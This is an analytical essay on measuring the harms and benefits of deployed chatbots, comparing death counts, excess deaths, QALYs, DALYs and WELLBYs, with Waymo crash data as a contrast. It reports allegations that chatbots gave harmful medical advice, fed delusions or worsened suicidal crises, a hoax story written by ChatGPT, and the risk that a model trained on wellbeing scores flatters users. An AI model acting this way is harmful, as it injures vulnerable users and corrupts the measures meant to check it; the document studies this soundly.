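# Choosing outcome measures for the harms and benefits of deployed AI

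## What it means to add up an AI system's effects on its users

An outcome measure is a unit for stating how much something changes people's lives. Public health agencies use such units to compare a vaccine with a road barrier, and health economists use them to judge whether a new drug is worth its price. Chatbots and other general-purpose AI systems now reach so many people that people also ask whether a given system does its users more good than harm, by how much, and in what unit. A company that releases a model has in effect judged that it does more good than harm, usually without naming the unit.

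### How many people, and for what

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's users at 1.2 billion a week, and Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) gives its figure in the title. Adding the two figures would not give the total number of users, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and because many people use both products. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and found that 44% used ChatGPT, 24% used Gemini and 49% used any chatbot, so at least 19% must use both ChatGPT and Gemini. About a quarter of adults used a chatbot every day.

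Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows that what people use AI for varies with age.

| Use of chatbots | All US adults | Aged 18 to 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% | 54% |
| Tasks at work (employed adults only) | 38% | 41% |
| Medical advice | 20% | 27% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% |
| Companionship | 4% | 7% |

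Counting messages instead of people gives a different picture. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines files published by OpenAI, in which a language model sorts a million consumer ChatGPT messages a month by topic. Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring, ideas and health and fitness questions, made up 28.1% of messages in September 2026. Writing made up 21.4%, pictures and other media 8.8%, and help with programming, maths and data analysis 4.6%. Work accounted for 32.2% of messages, down from 51.6% in July 2024. The files leave out company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, so they probably understate business use, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges. Even so, a measure of workplace output would miss about two-thirds of messages from personal accounts.

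Health is a good example of how much the picture of an AI system's effects depends on what one counts. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people, about a quarter of the company's weekly users, bring health questions to ChatGPT each week. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* compares this with 230 million in January. But OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) still used the 230 million figure in mid-June, so some of the apparent growth may be a late correction.

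Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations shared by a panel of US volunteers. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, but 49% of the panel had at least one conversation in the year that touched on it. A classifier that picked out every conversation about health, including emotional support, put the share at 22%. Emotional support was the largest category, at a fifth of these conversations, or roughly 4% of all conversations. All of these figures can be correct, but each would give a different estimate of the size of the same effect.

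### Effects as differences, and the form of a tally

An AI system's effect on its users is the difference between what they do or experience with it and a baseline, which is what they would have done or experienced without it. For example, a user gains little from sensible advice about a rash if a pharmacist would have given the same advice that afternoon, and loses little from bad advice if a web search would have turned up the same mistake. Much of the disagreement over particular totals is about which baseline to use.

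Surveys often ask respondents to weigh the benefits against the harms themselves. Pew asked US adults whether chatbots help or hurt various parts of their lives. For productivity, 30% said help and 5% said hurt. The figures were 8% and 5% for happiness, and 6% and 7% for relationships. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so the 36% who said "neither" on happiness are nearly three-quarters of users. To answer such questions, people have to guess how their lives would have gone without chatbots. Other surveys ask about effects on other people. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reported a later Pew poll in which 39% said chatbots do more to hurt people who turn to them for loneliness, and 19% said they do more to help. Few adults use chatbots for company, so most of those answers cannot be based on experience.

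A randomised trial has a comparison group, so researchers do not have to guess what users would have done without the AI system. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports such a trial of access to a healthcare chatbot. Access made no material difference to whether patients kept appointments, bought medication or completed diagnostic tests. However, patients with access were less satisfied overall, found communication with their physicians less smooth and had less intention of following medical advice. The researchers decline to say whether the net effect on welfare was positive or negative. This is reasonable, because adding up the effects requires deciding how much each one matters.

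The general form of such a total, or tally, is short:

$$T = \sum_{k} n_k \times \Delta_k \times t_k \times w_k$$

Here *k* runs over every effect included in the sum. For each effect, *n* is the number of people affected, Δ is the average size of the change from baseline, *t* is how long the change lasts, and *w* is the weight, meaning how much one unit of that change counts. Harms enter as negative numbers. The number of people, size and duration are in principle matters of fact, even when they are hard to find out. Choosing the weights and deciding which effects to include are value judgments. Multiplying the terms is also a value judgment, because it allows a tiny change for a million people to equal a large change for a handful.

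Most of the debate over outcome measures concerns four ways of filling in this formula.

A mortality count is the number of deaths a system causes minus the number it prevents. Every death has the same weight, and everything short of death has a weight of zero.

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year in full health or its equivalent in years of poorer health. A health weight, which is 1 for full health and 0 for death, converts years of poorer health into QALYs.

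A disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, is a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Because DALYs count losses, the scale runs from 0 for full health to 1 for death, and a beneficial system averts DALYs.

A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is one point on a 0 to 10 scale of life satisfaction for one person for one year. It is based on people's own ratings of their lives, so it includes anything that changes those ratings, whether or not it relates to health.

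An invented example shows how much the result depends on the choice of measure. Suppose a health chatbot reassures 10 million worried people, whose life satisfaction rises by 0.1 points for three months. Their scores on a health questionnaire do not change. The chatbot also wrongly reassures 2,000 people, who then see a doctor late. None of them dies, but for two years their health weight is 0.2 lower and their life satisfaction 0.5 points lower than they would have been.

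| Measure | Reassured users | Late to the doctor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality count | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QALYs | 0 | −800 | −800 |
| WELLBYs | +250,000 | −2,000 | +248,000 |

The chatbot can be judged harmless, harmful or a large success on the same facts. The table contains no errors of arithmetic or measurement. The three totals differ because each unit counts different changes and weights them differently, so choosing a unit partly determines the answer.

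### What belongs in the sum

There is no agreed list of effects from which to choose a common unit. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, find no systematic or agreed list of harms in fields from cybersecurity to ethics, and propose their own. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) likewise reports no widely accepted taxonomy of effects on society at large. Many lists do exist. One, developed from records of AI incidents, has 9 top-level categories and 69 sub-categories, according to the survey *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026).

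The lists also differ in content, depending on whom their makers listened to. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) builds a taxonomy of harms from Reddit posts. Two annotators compared it with a well-known taxonomy from MIT. Both cover over-reliance and unreliable output, but only MIT's covers environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems. Reddit users complained of wrongful account bans, having no human to appeal to, and surprise bills, which an expert would probably not have thought of. The annotators could connect these complaints only loosely to MIT's entry on lack of transparency.

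Summing a list of this kind also risks double counting. The Reddit taxonomy has one category for addiction, dependency and over-reliance and another for severe mental health crises. The first can lead to the second, so a tally with a row for each may count one person's suffering twice. Participants in a Stanford workshop, summarised in Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety*, asked for clearer taxonomies and urged researchers to separate harmful outcomes from the mechanisms that produce them. That distinction is essential for a tally, which should have rows only for outcomes.

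*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) reports that there are more and more tools for measuring AI risk but no mature, widely adopted way to classify or measure whether a system delivers value to the people it affects. A tally with detailed rows for harm and one vague row for "usefulness" will lean towards harm, however carefully someone fills it in.

The research literature cannot stand in for a tally either. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 768 studies of AI and human wellbeing and found that 44% portrayed the effects as positive and 46% as negative. A share of papers contains none of the quantities in the formula, so this split does not show that benefits and harms are about even. In addition, 54% of the studies were conceptual, with no data on anyone. Studies of income and health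 leaned positive, while those of inequality, social cohesion and employment leaned negative. How people rate their own lives was among the least studied subjects. The main searches also ended in December 2024, before much of the growth in use.

### Four kinds of release decision

Totals of this kind matter because someone has to use them to make release decisions. In practice, a developer can launch a model or feature, roll it out to more people, change how it behaves while people are using it, or withdraw it from some or all users. Each decision requires a different comparison.

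OpenAI's health features supply examples of the first three within a single year. In January 2026 the company launched a separate health section in ChatGPT for a limited group. By mid-June it had moved free users to a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, which handled health questions better. That was a change of behaviour, so the effect that matters is the difference between the new model and the old one. On 23 July it rolled out the health section to adults across the United States. By then it had evidence from the early group, including the finding that over 70% of their health conversations took place outside the health section. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT* (2026) noted that a lawsuit had sought to block the release a day earlier.

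Withdrawing a model may take more from the people who took to it than its launch first gave them, because they have since built habits around it. Six months after signing up, ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The comparison leaves out people who sent nothing in their first four weeks, so it describes those who took to the product.

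### Six tests for a measure

Social scientists already have criteria for a good measure. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, list validity, reliability, feasibility and usability, and hold that an invalid measure should not be used, whatever its other merits. For the outcomes of deployed AI systems, these criteria become six more specific tests: coverage, sensitivity, attribution, fairness between people, resistance to manipulation, and speed.

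A measure has good coverage if it includes the effects and the people that matter. Existing measures do poorly on this. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) gathered nearly 800 measures from the computing literature on AI ethics and found that most assess a model or its outputs, and that many have no connection to the place where someone experiences harm. Measures can also leave people out. A tally limited to users would omit children who are harmed without ever using an AI system, such as those whom other people depict in synthetic images. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) includes such harms in its analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children.

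A measure can be insensitive to an effect it is supposed to cover. In the healthcare chatbot trial, for example, records of appointments, purchases and tests showed no effect, while patients' own reports showed a loss.

Attribution means estimating how much of a change the AI system caused. This is hard for chatbots because much of their effect depends on what the user does next. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that outside work, people mostly use ChatGPT to ask for information, and an answer changes nothing until someone acts on it, often after talking to other people too. Random assignment helps, but some people who are offered a chatbot won't use it. In the healthcare trial, the researchers therefore compared everyone offered the chatbot with everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it, and separately estimated the effect on actual users. In the simplest case, the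 effect on users is the difference in average outcomes between the two groups divided by the difference in usage. If an offer lowers average satisfaction by 2 points and 40% of those offered use the chatbot, using it lowers satisfaction by an average of 5 points, provided that the offer alone did not affect the rest and nobody in the comparison group had access.

Fairness between people has a precise formulation in the work of Truong and colleagues. They separate morally decisive factors, *d*, which can justify different treatment (greater medical need, say), from morally arbitrary ones, *s*, which cannot. A system *h* is fair if the distribution *F* of harm or benefit satisfies

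$$F^h(\cdot \mid s, d) = F^h(\cdot \mid s', d)$$

for every level of *d* and any two groups *s* and *s′*. In words, people with the same claim should face the same prospects whatever group they belong to. A total cannot reveal whether this holds, since it is the same number whoever gains and whoever loses. The instrument can be unfair too. Truong and colleagues cite work by Sap and colleagues (2019) in which toxicity measures flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content, and a harm tally that relied on such flags would inherit the error.

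A measure's resistance to manipulation matters more for AI than for most products, because a developer can train an AI system directly on the measure. *Position* (2026), a call for language models that serve users' long-term wellbeing, recommends asking volunteers how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation, with established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. It proposes using the answers for evaluation first and for training only after validation. This order is sensible because a model trained to raise people's ratings may do so by improving their lives or by flattering them into answering more cheerfully, and the two would look the same in the score.

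The better measures tend to be too slow. OpenAI expanded its health features from a limited group to a national rollout in about six months and changed the underlying models during that time. A study that follows users for two years would produce results about a model that few of them still use. The measures available in time for the company's decisions were rubrics that physicians wrote to grade the model's answers on points such as accuracy and when to refer someone to a doctor. Scores on such rubrics are stand-in measures, which are easier to observe than the outcome itself, and they are available before a release because they need no patients.

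## The case for counting deaths

Deaths are the easiest measure of an AI system's effects to explain, because readers don't have to learn an economist's scale to see that fewer is better. Governments were registering deaths, with the person's age and a cause, long before AI companies existed, so a company cannot change the definition when it dislikes the results. Some AI laws also use numbers of deaths as thresholds.

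Milder outcomes leave more room for argument. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists judged whether ChatGPT's replies to users in distress were acceptable, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Whether someone has died is much easier to agree on. Road injuries fall somewhere in between. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its cars' injury crashes with those of human drivers, but it has to assume that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, which raises the human figure by nearly half. Road deaths need little such adjustment because very few go unreported.

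Deaths are also harder to manipulate than users' ratings, because a developer has no shortcut to fewer death certificates.

The weak point of counting deaths is causation. A death certificate may list suicide or a seizure as the cause, but it does not record whether a chatbot played a part. There are three main ways to work that out.

### Lists, attribution and excess deaths

The simplest method is to list known cases. Journalists, lawyers or volunteers collect reports of people who died after using an AI system. This is quick and needs no statistics, but the number of deaths that someone has linked to the system may be far from the number it caused.

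Case-by-case attribution goes further. An investigator examines each death and estimates the probability that the person would have lived without the AI system. Ten deaths with a probability of 30% each add up to three deaths caused. The same reasoning applies to survivors who might otherwise have died, so the mortality count is

$$M = \sum_i p_i - \sum_j q_j$$

where *p* is the probability that the system caused death *i*, and *q* is the probability that it prevented the death of survivor *j*.

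Excess deaths leave individual stories aside. A statistician takes the number of deaths in a population, *D*, and subtracts the number that would have occurred without the AI system:

$$E = D - \sum_a N_a \, r_a$$

Here *N* is the number of people in age group *a*, and *r* is that group's death rate without the system. The result automatically includes rescues and unnoticed harms, because both change *D*. The method depends on an accurate estimate of *r*.

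All three methods can count life-years lost instead of deaths, by weighting each death by the years the person would otherwise have lived. A 16-year-old loses more than 60 years on average and an 85-year-old about six. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appealed to a similar intuition when discussing assisted dying with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, contrasting a depressed teenager with a terminally ill 85-year-old (The Singju Post, *Transcript of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s interview on The Tucker Carlson Show*, 2025). A mortality count treats the two deaths as equal, which people who think every death should count the same will see as a point in its favour.

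Counting life-years also solves a problem with time. Everyone dies eventually, so preventing a death means postponing it. Suppose a chatbot helps someone through a crisis in March and the person dies in November. A tally of deaths prevented would include this person if it closed in September but not if it closed in December. The benefit in life-years is eight months whenever the tally closes.

### The public record

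The public evidence of deaths comes mostly from lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI and Altman over their son's suicide. *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025) reports seven more suits that November, four of them over people who had died by suicide. *Chatbots and Suicide* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025), by Stacey Freedenthal, a social worker who specialises in suicide prevention, reports 11 suicides publicly linked to chatbots between March 2023 and December 2025. Freedenthal stresses that these links do not show that chatbots caused the deaths.

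A list of users' suicides would leave out other deaths in the record. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit over a 31-year-old woman in Seattle who died of a seizure. Her family alleges that ChatGPT had advised her on lowering the dose of her epilepsy medicine. Freedenthal also mentions a couple of cases in which someone killed another person after long use of ChatGPT.

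The length of such a list depends partly on who is looking for cases. Two legal organisations working together filed the seven suits of November 2025 on a single day. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a republished investigation, reports that OpenAI's investigators were at first searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not search conversations for signs of self-harm.

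Incident databases are no easier to turn into a death toll. The AI Incident Database's *Large-Scale Mental Health Crises Allegedly Associated with ChatGPT Interactions* is a single entry covering hundreds of thousands of people. Its incident date, 27 October 2025, is the day OpenAI published its estimates of users in distress, not the date of any harm. The entry mentions deaths but gives no count. The death of one 16-year-old has a separate entry, so adding up entries would give one teenager the same weight as hundreds of thousands of people, some of whom may not have been harmed.

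The lawsuits have also done little to establish causes. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* points out that companies settle many of them before a court can decide whether the chatbot made the difference. The article argues that nobody could decide this with confidence, since psychiatrists often fail to foresee their own patients' suicides. It cites a literature review in which about half of the people who died by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the preceding week or month. Techdirt accepts that some conversations can make a crisis worse. Its argument is a good reason to attach wide margins to each *p*, but not to set *p* at zero. An investigator with the full conversation often has more evidence than a psychiatrist who must rely on what a patient is willing to disclose.

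Some deaths are easier to attribute than others. In the epilepsy case, a lower dose can cause a seizure by a known physical route, although the woman was already having seizures almost daily before she began using ChatGPT. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) concerns a harder case, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. If she would otherwise have told no one, the chatbot's failure to save her does not change the number of deaths. If she would have told her mother, using the chatbot may have kept her from getting help that would have saved her life, even if every reply was kind. Freedenthal cites a study in which only 45% of people who died by suicide had let others know, directly or indirectly, so both possibilities are plausible.

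### Flagged conversations and Altman's figure

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was 1.2 million people out of about 800 million weekly users at the time. This appears to be the company's only public estimate of the share. OpenAI now reports 1.2 billion weekly users, so the same share would be 1.8 million people, but the share may have changed.

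The figure is uncertain because, as OpenAI explains in a footnote, even an accurate test for a rare condition flags many people who do not have it. If one person in 10,000 has a disease, a test that finds every case but wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000 will flag, among a million people, 100 who are ill and about 1,000 who are well. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, two-thirds of the 0.15% it reports would be false alarms. The company does not give the actual error rate. It also warns that later figures may not be comparable, because its definitions and methods will change.

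Even a perfect count of flagged users would be only a loose proxy for deaths. At the world suicide rate, about one person in 580,000 dies by suicide each week, so there would be roughly 870 flagged users for every death expected among users. Some users who die would never have been flagged. OpenAI also estimated that its safeguards and model updates had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by 65%. That is probably an improvement, but it cannot be included in a count of deaths because no one knows how many unsatisfactory replies correspond to one death.

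Altman told Carlson that about 15,000 people die by suicide each week and about 10% of the world uses ChatGPT, so about 1,500 people a week use it and still take their own lives. *I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched* (Roytburg, 2025) gives the World Health Organization's figure of about 720,000 suicides a year. That is about 13,800 a week, which would lower Altman's estimate to about 1,400.

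Altman added that these people had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide, and said, "We probably didn't save their lives." The arithmetic does not support the first claim, since it would give the same answer if none of them had ever raised the subject. The figure of 1,500 is an estimate of how many users would die by suicide if ChatGPT had no effect, not of how many deaths it caused or could have prevented.

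### What coincidence alone would produce

The same calculation with current numbers shows how hard it is to find an AI system's effect in death statistics. The world suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. With 1.2 billion users and no effect from ChatGPT,

$$1{,}200{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{9}{100{,}000} = 108{,}000 \text{ deaths a year}$$

or about 2,100 a week. Many of these people will have used ChatGPT in their last days, simply because so many people use it.

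Eleven suicides have been publicly linked to chatbots. Among 100 million users, a twelfth of the present number, there would be about 9,000 suicides a year even if chatbots had no effect, so the number of linked cases is not evidence that chatbots raise the suicide rate. The content of the conversations does count as evidence, and in some cases it is disturbing. Freedenthal makes a similar comparison with therapy. About 10% of Americans who die by suicide, nearly 5,000 people a year, have seen a mental health professional in the previous week, and nobody takes that overlap as proof that therapy causes suicide.

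But the calculation does not show that chatbots are harmless either, because ChatGPT could cause or prevent several hundred deaths a year without a detectable change in the total. Even if the general suicide rate stayed constant, chance alone would make the yearly number vary by about 330 in either direction (the square root of 108,000). The rate also often changes by more than 1% for reasons unrelated to AI, and a 1% change would move the expected number by about 1,080 deaths a year.

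The choice of suicide rate is a larger source of uncertainty. The world rate includes young children, who very rarely die by suicide and rarely use ChatGPT, and it averages over countries with very different rates. The United States had almost 50,000 suicides in 2023, about 15 per 100,000 people. At that rate, the expected number of suicides among ChatGPT's users would be 180,000 a year instead of 108,000. This difference of 72,000 comes only from changing the comparison population, and it is far larger than any plausible effect of the chatbot.

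In *What If AI Chatbots Are Saving Lives?*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Omary and Huddleston (2026) use national trends to argue against a US bill that would restrict minors' access to chatbots. American suicide rates rose from about 2000, then levelled off and fell slightly after 2018 while generative AI spread. Omary and Huddleston argue that if chatbots were a meaningful driver of adolescent suicide, suicide rates should have risen as chatbot use grew.

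This would be a good argument against a very large effect, but it is a weak one against an effect of the size at issue. One percent of American suicides is about 500 deaths a year, and a change that small is hard to see in the national trend. Much of the levelling-off also happened before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. The trend cannot show that chatbots save lives either.

A randomised trial would avoid the problem of choosing a rate, but researchers would need to follow about 17 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in a death rate of 9 per 100,000. OpenAI has enough users for that, and could in principle give a new safeguard to some of them before others. It would still have to find out who had died, because a chatbot company usually sees only that a user's messages have stopped, which also happens when someone switches to a competitor.

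Excess deaths are therefore better for measuring large effects than small ones. They can give a rough upper limit on the harm a system is doing, and that limit would be more informative for a narrow group, such as teenagers who use companion chatbots heavily, if the harm is concentrated there. For chatbots in general use, the numbers people quote come from lists.

### Rescues, vivid cases and everything short of death

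Lists of deaths have a bias that more careful collecting will not remove. A death leaves a certificate, a grieving family and sometimes a record of the last conversations. When a chatbot helps someone through a night they might not have survived, there is no official record, and the person may never mention it. Such a list therefore gives some of the first sum in the formula for *M* and none of the second.

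There is some evidence that chatbots have prevented suicides. Omary and Huddleston describe a study of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which 30 people reported that it had saved them from suicide. Freedenthal adds that participants volunteered this in answer to other questions, without being asked about suicide. That makes the reports more credible, and a direct question might have produced more of them.

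However, the study cannot show how many deaths Replika prevented. It surveyed people who were alive and using the app, so it missed anyone who had died or had stopped using it after a bad experience. It had no comparison group, and participants had to judge what would have happened without the chatbot, which is hard to know. Most people who think about suicide do not die by it, so many who sincerely feel that a chatbot saved them would have survived anyway.

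Scaling up the result shows that it is far from a count of prevented deaths. The 30 users were about 3% of the sample, and 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would be 36 million people, fifty times the number who die by suicide worldwide each year. Either Replika's users are very unlike most chatbot users, or "saved me from suicide" usually describes something other than a prevented death, and probably both are true.

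Individual testimony has other weaknesses. Freedenthal reports that one viral story, about ChatGPT saving someone during a heart attack, was a hoax that ChatGPT had written. A woman told the *Boston Globe* that ChatGPT had stopped her from killing herself several times, and a register of rescues would need a rule on whether to count her once or several times. But Freedenthal finds many of the accounts believable and has spoken to some of the people involved, so it would be a mistake to treat rescues as zero, which is the default when only deaths are listed. Omary and Huddleston suggest that there may be dozens of unseen good outcomes for every suicide or episode of psychosis. They may be right, but they offer no data for the ratio, and a good outcome is usually much less than a life saved.

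Vivid cases also tend to draw attention away from common ones. A teenager who died after months of intimate conversation with a chatbot is more memorable than a middle-aged man who put off seeing a doctor because a chatbot had reassured him, and died of a treatable illness. His family may never learn that he asked a chatbot. Such reassurance could easily account for more deaths than the cases in the newspapers, or for fewer, and a list of known cases can't show which. Nor can it show how many people saw a doctor in time because a chatbot urged them to.

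Lists of deaths also describe past models. The November 2025 suits concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models released from May 2024 to July 2026. Newer models responded significantly better to users in obvious crisis, though they sometimes still struggled when a crisis came up in creative writing or roleplay. Because models change, a decision about releasing a new one should not rest on how many people died after talking to a model from two years earlier.

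Finally, a mortality count leaves out every outcome other than death. Three of the seven people in the November 2025 suits survived. One, a 48-year-old man in Ontario, alleges that ChatGPT drew him into delusions that harmed his finances, reputation and mental health. The count excludes both the harm he alleges and the useful help that hundreds of millions of people got with homework, a tax form or a worrying rash.

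### Why counting works for driverless cars

Driverless cars show what is needed for counting deaths to work. Exposure can be measured in miles driven, and police records give a rate for human drivers on similar roads. Crashes also happen at a known time and place, and federal rules require companies to report them. Chatbots have no comparable unit of exposure, because a thousand messages about a spreadsheet do not carry the same risk as a thousand messages about despair. Any harm that follows a conversation may also happen weeks later and somewhere else.

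By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance, after adjusting for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The last two columns of this table follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

| Outcome | Human crashes per million miles | Human crashes expected over Waymo's distance | Waymo's crashes |
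|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | about 1,020 | about 180 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | about 440 | about 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | about 58 | about 3 |

Independent research has reached similar conclusions. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% below that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

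These comparisons have limits. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and the human benchmark leaves out freeways. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars now carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California. Human-driven cars always have at least a driver who could be injured, so some of the gap in injuries may come from Waymo's empty cars. But empty seats don't protect people outside the car, and Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Even if all of Waymo's injury crashes had happened on half of its miles, its rate on those miles would be little more than a third of the human rate.

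Even with all these advantages, deaths are too rare to be a useful measure of Waymo's safety. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's distance. If Waymo's cars were five times safer, they would most likely cause one death or none. But human drivers would also cause one or none about one time in six, by luck, so a count that low would not be convincing evidence that Waymo's cars are safer.

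Chance variation shrinks, relative to the total, as the number of events grows. With *N* expected events, it is typically about √*N*, or 1/√*N* as a share of the total. That is 3% for the 1,020 injury crashes, 13% for the 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and 55% for the three deaths. Waymo would have to drive nearly 5 billion miles, about 18 times its distance so far, before deaths gave as clear a comparison as serious injuries do now, and its software would have changed many times by then.

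Common outcomes are faster to measure, but they depend more on judgment. To compare minor crashes, Teoh and colleagues had to read the companies' descriptions of each incident and decide whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They judged that only 22% were reportable or possibly reportable, and they consider this kind of reading unsustainable as the number of incidents grows. Waymo's category of serious injury or death avoids much of this work because it relies on the severity that police officers recorded. But it gives the same weight to a crash that kills someone as to one that breaks someone's leg. Deciding how many serious injuries are as bad as one death requires a scale of health.

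## The case for health-adjusted life years

Health-adjusted life years put injury, illness and death on one scale. Suppose a broken leg lowers someone's health weight by 0.3 for three months. The loss is 0.3 × 0.25 years, or 0.075 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A death that takes away 40 years of full health is a loss of 40 QALYs, equal to about 530 such fractures. On that scale, serious injuries and deaths in Waymo crashes could be added into one total without counting an injury the same as a death.

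Health-adjusted life years can also measure the effect of a seizure, a month of delusions or a depression that lifts. The total therefore includes harm to people who survived, which a mortality count leaves out, and the benefit when a chatbot helps someone catch an illness early.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth paying for, and has compared them in QALYs for more than twenty years. NICE (2026) now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained. The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates how much health each country loses to each disease, uses DALYs. An AI company that adopted either unit could use published weights for many conditions, so outsiders could check its calculations and the company could not easily pick weights that favour its product.

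### From a questionnaire to a QALY

Calculating QALYs starts with a description of someone's health. NICE prefers a questionnaire called EQ-5D, on which people rate their problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version has three levels of severity for each, and a newer one has five. The five answers form a code, such as 11122, which on the older version means no problems with the first three and moderate problems with the last two. The code is only a label, so nobody can tell from the digits whether 31111 is better or worse than 11113.

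Turning the code into a health weight takes a survey of the public. In a time trade-off, an interviewer asks someone to imagine living for ten years in a given state and then offers a shorter life in full health. The interviewer adjusts the length of the healthy life until the person finds the two equally good. The weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{healthy years accepted}}{\text{years in the state}}$$

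so someone who would accept 7.5 healthy years in place of ten years with moderate pain and anxiety gives that state a weight of 0.75.

In a standard gamble, people choose between ten years in the state for certain and a gamble that brings either ten years of full health or immediate death. If someone finds the options equally good when the risk of death is 20%, their weight for the state is 0.8. The standard gamble and the time trade-off can give different weights to the same state. People who care little about the distant future are more willing to give up the last years of life, which lowers time trade-off weights, and people who dread any risk of dying will accept only a small one, which raises standard gamble weights.

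The five-level questionnaire describes 3,125 health states, too many for interviewers to ask about each one. For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), 1,200 UK adults each valued ten of 102 selected states, and a statistical model estimated values for the rest. The model behind the older UK weights, from the 1990s, for example, starts at 1 and subtracts 0.081 for having any problem, 0.123 for moderate pain and 0.071 for moderate anxiety or depression. State 11122, which has only those two problems, therefore scores 0.725. The model subtracts a further amount if any problem is extreme. NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would replace the old set with the new one, according to Lamb's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026), written for the UK drug industry's trade body.

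The last step multiplies each weight by the time someone spends in that state and adds the results:

$$\text{QALYs} = \sum_i w_i \, t_i$$

Researchers usually measure health at a few dates and assume that it changes at a constant rate between them. The total therefore omits any crisis that begins and ends between two measurements.

### From paired comparisons to a DALY

DALYs add two kinds of loss:

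$$\text{DALYs} = \underbrace{\text{deaths} \times \text{remaining life expectancy}}_{\text{years of life lost}} + \underbrace{\text{cases} \times \text{duration} \times \text{weight}}_{\text{years lived with disability}}$$

"Disability" here means any loss of health, including a migraine. The disability weights in the 1996 Global Burden of Disease study came from ten health experts who rated 483 health states, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. Critics objected that the panel was too small, and recent rounds use answers from more than 60,000 members of the public.

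The survey question is simpler than a time trade-off. Respondents read short descriptions of two people and say which one is healthier. *Global, regional, and national burden of 12 mental disorders* lists surveys in nine countries, from Bangladesh to Sweden, and an open web survey. The analysts infer the distance between two health states from how many respondents agree. Under a standard statistical model, the distance is nearly seven times as large when 80% call the first person healthier as when 55% do. These answers don't place the states on a scale from full health to death, so the researchers also asked some respondents to compare programmes that prevent deaths with programmes that prevent lasting illness.

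QALY weights are therefore based on which life people would prefer to have, while DALY weights are based on who seems healthier. A state can be miserable without seeming very unhealthy, so DALYs are a poor measure of a person's overall welfare.

### One user's depression, in both units

Suppose someone with moderate depression starts talking to a chatbot, and as a result the depression is mild for the next six months. After that, the person is back to where they would have been anyway. If EQ-5D answers put the health weight at 0.8 instead of 0.6, the gain is

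$$(0.8 - 0.6) \times 0.5 = 0.1 \text{ QALYs}$$

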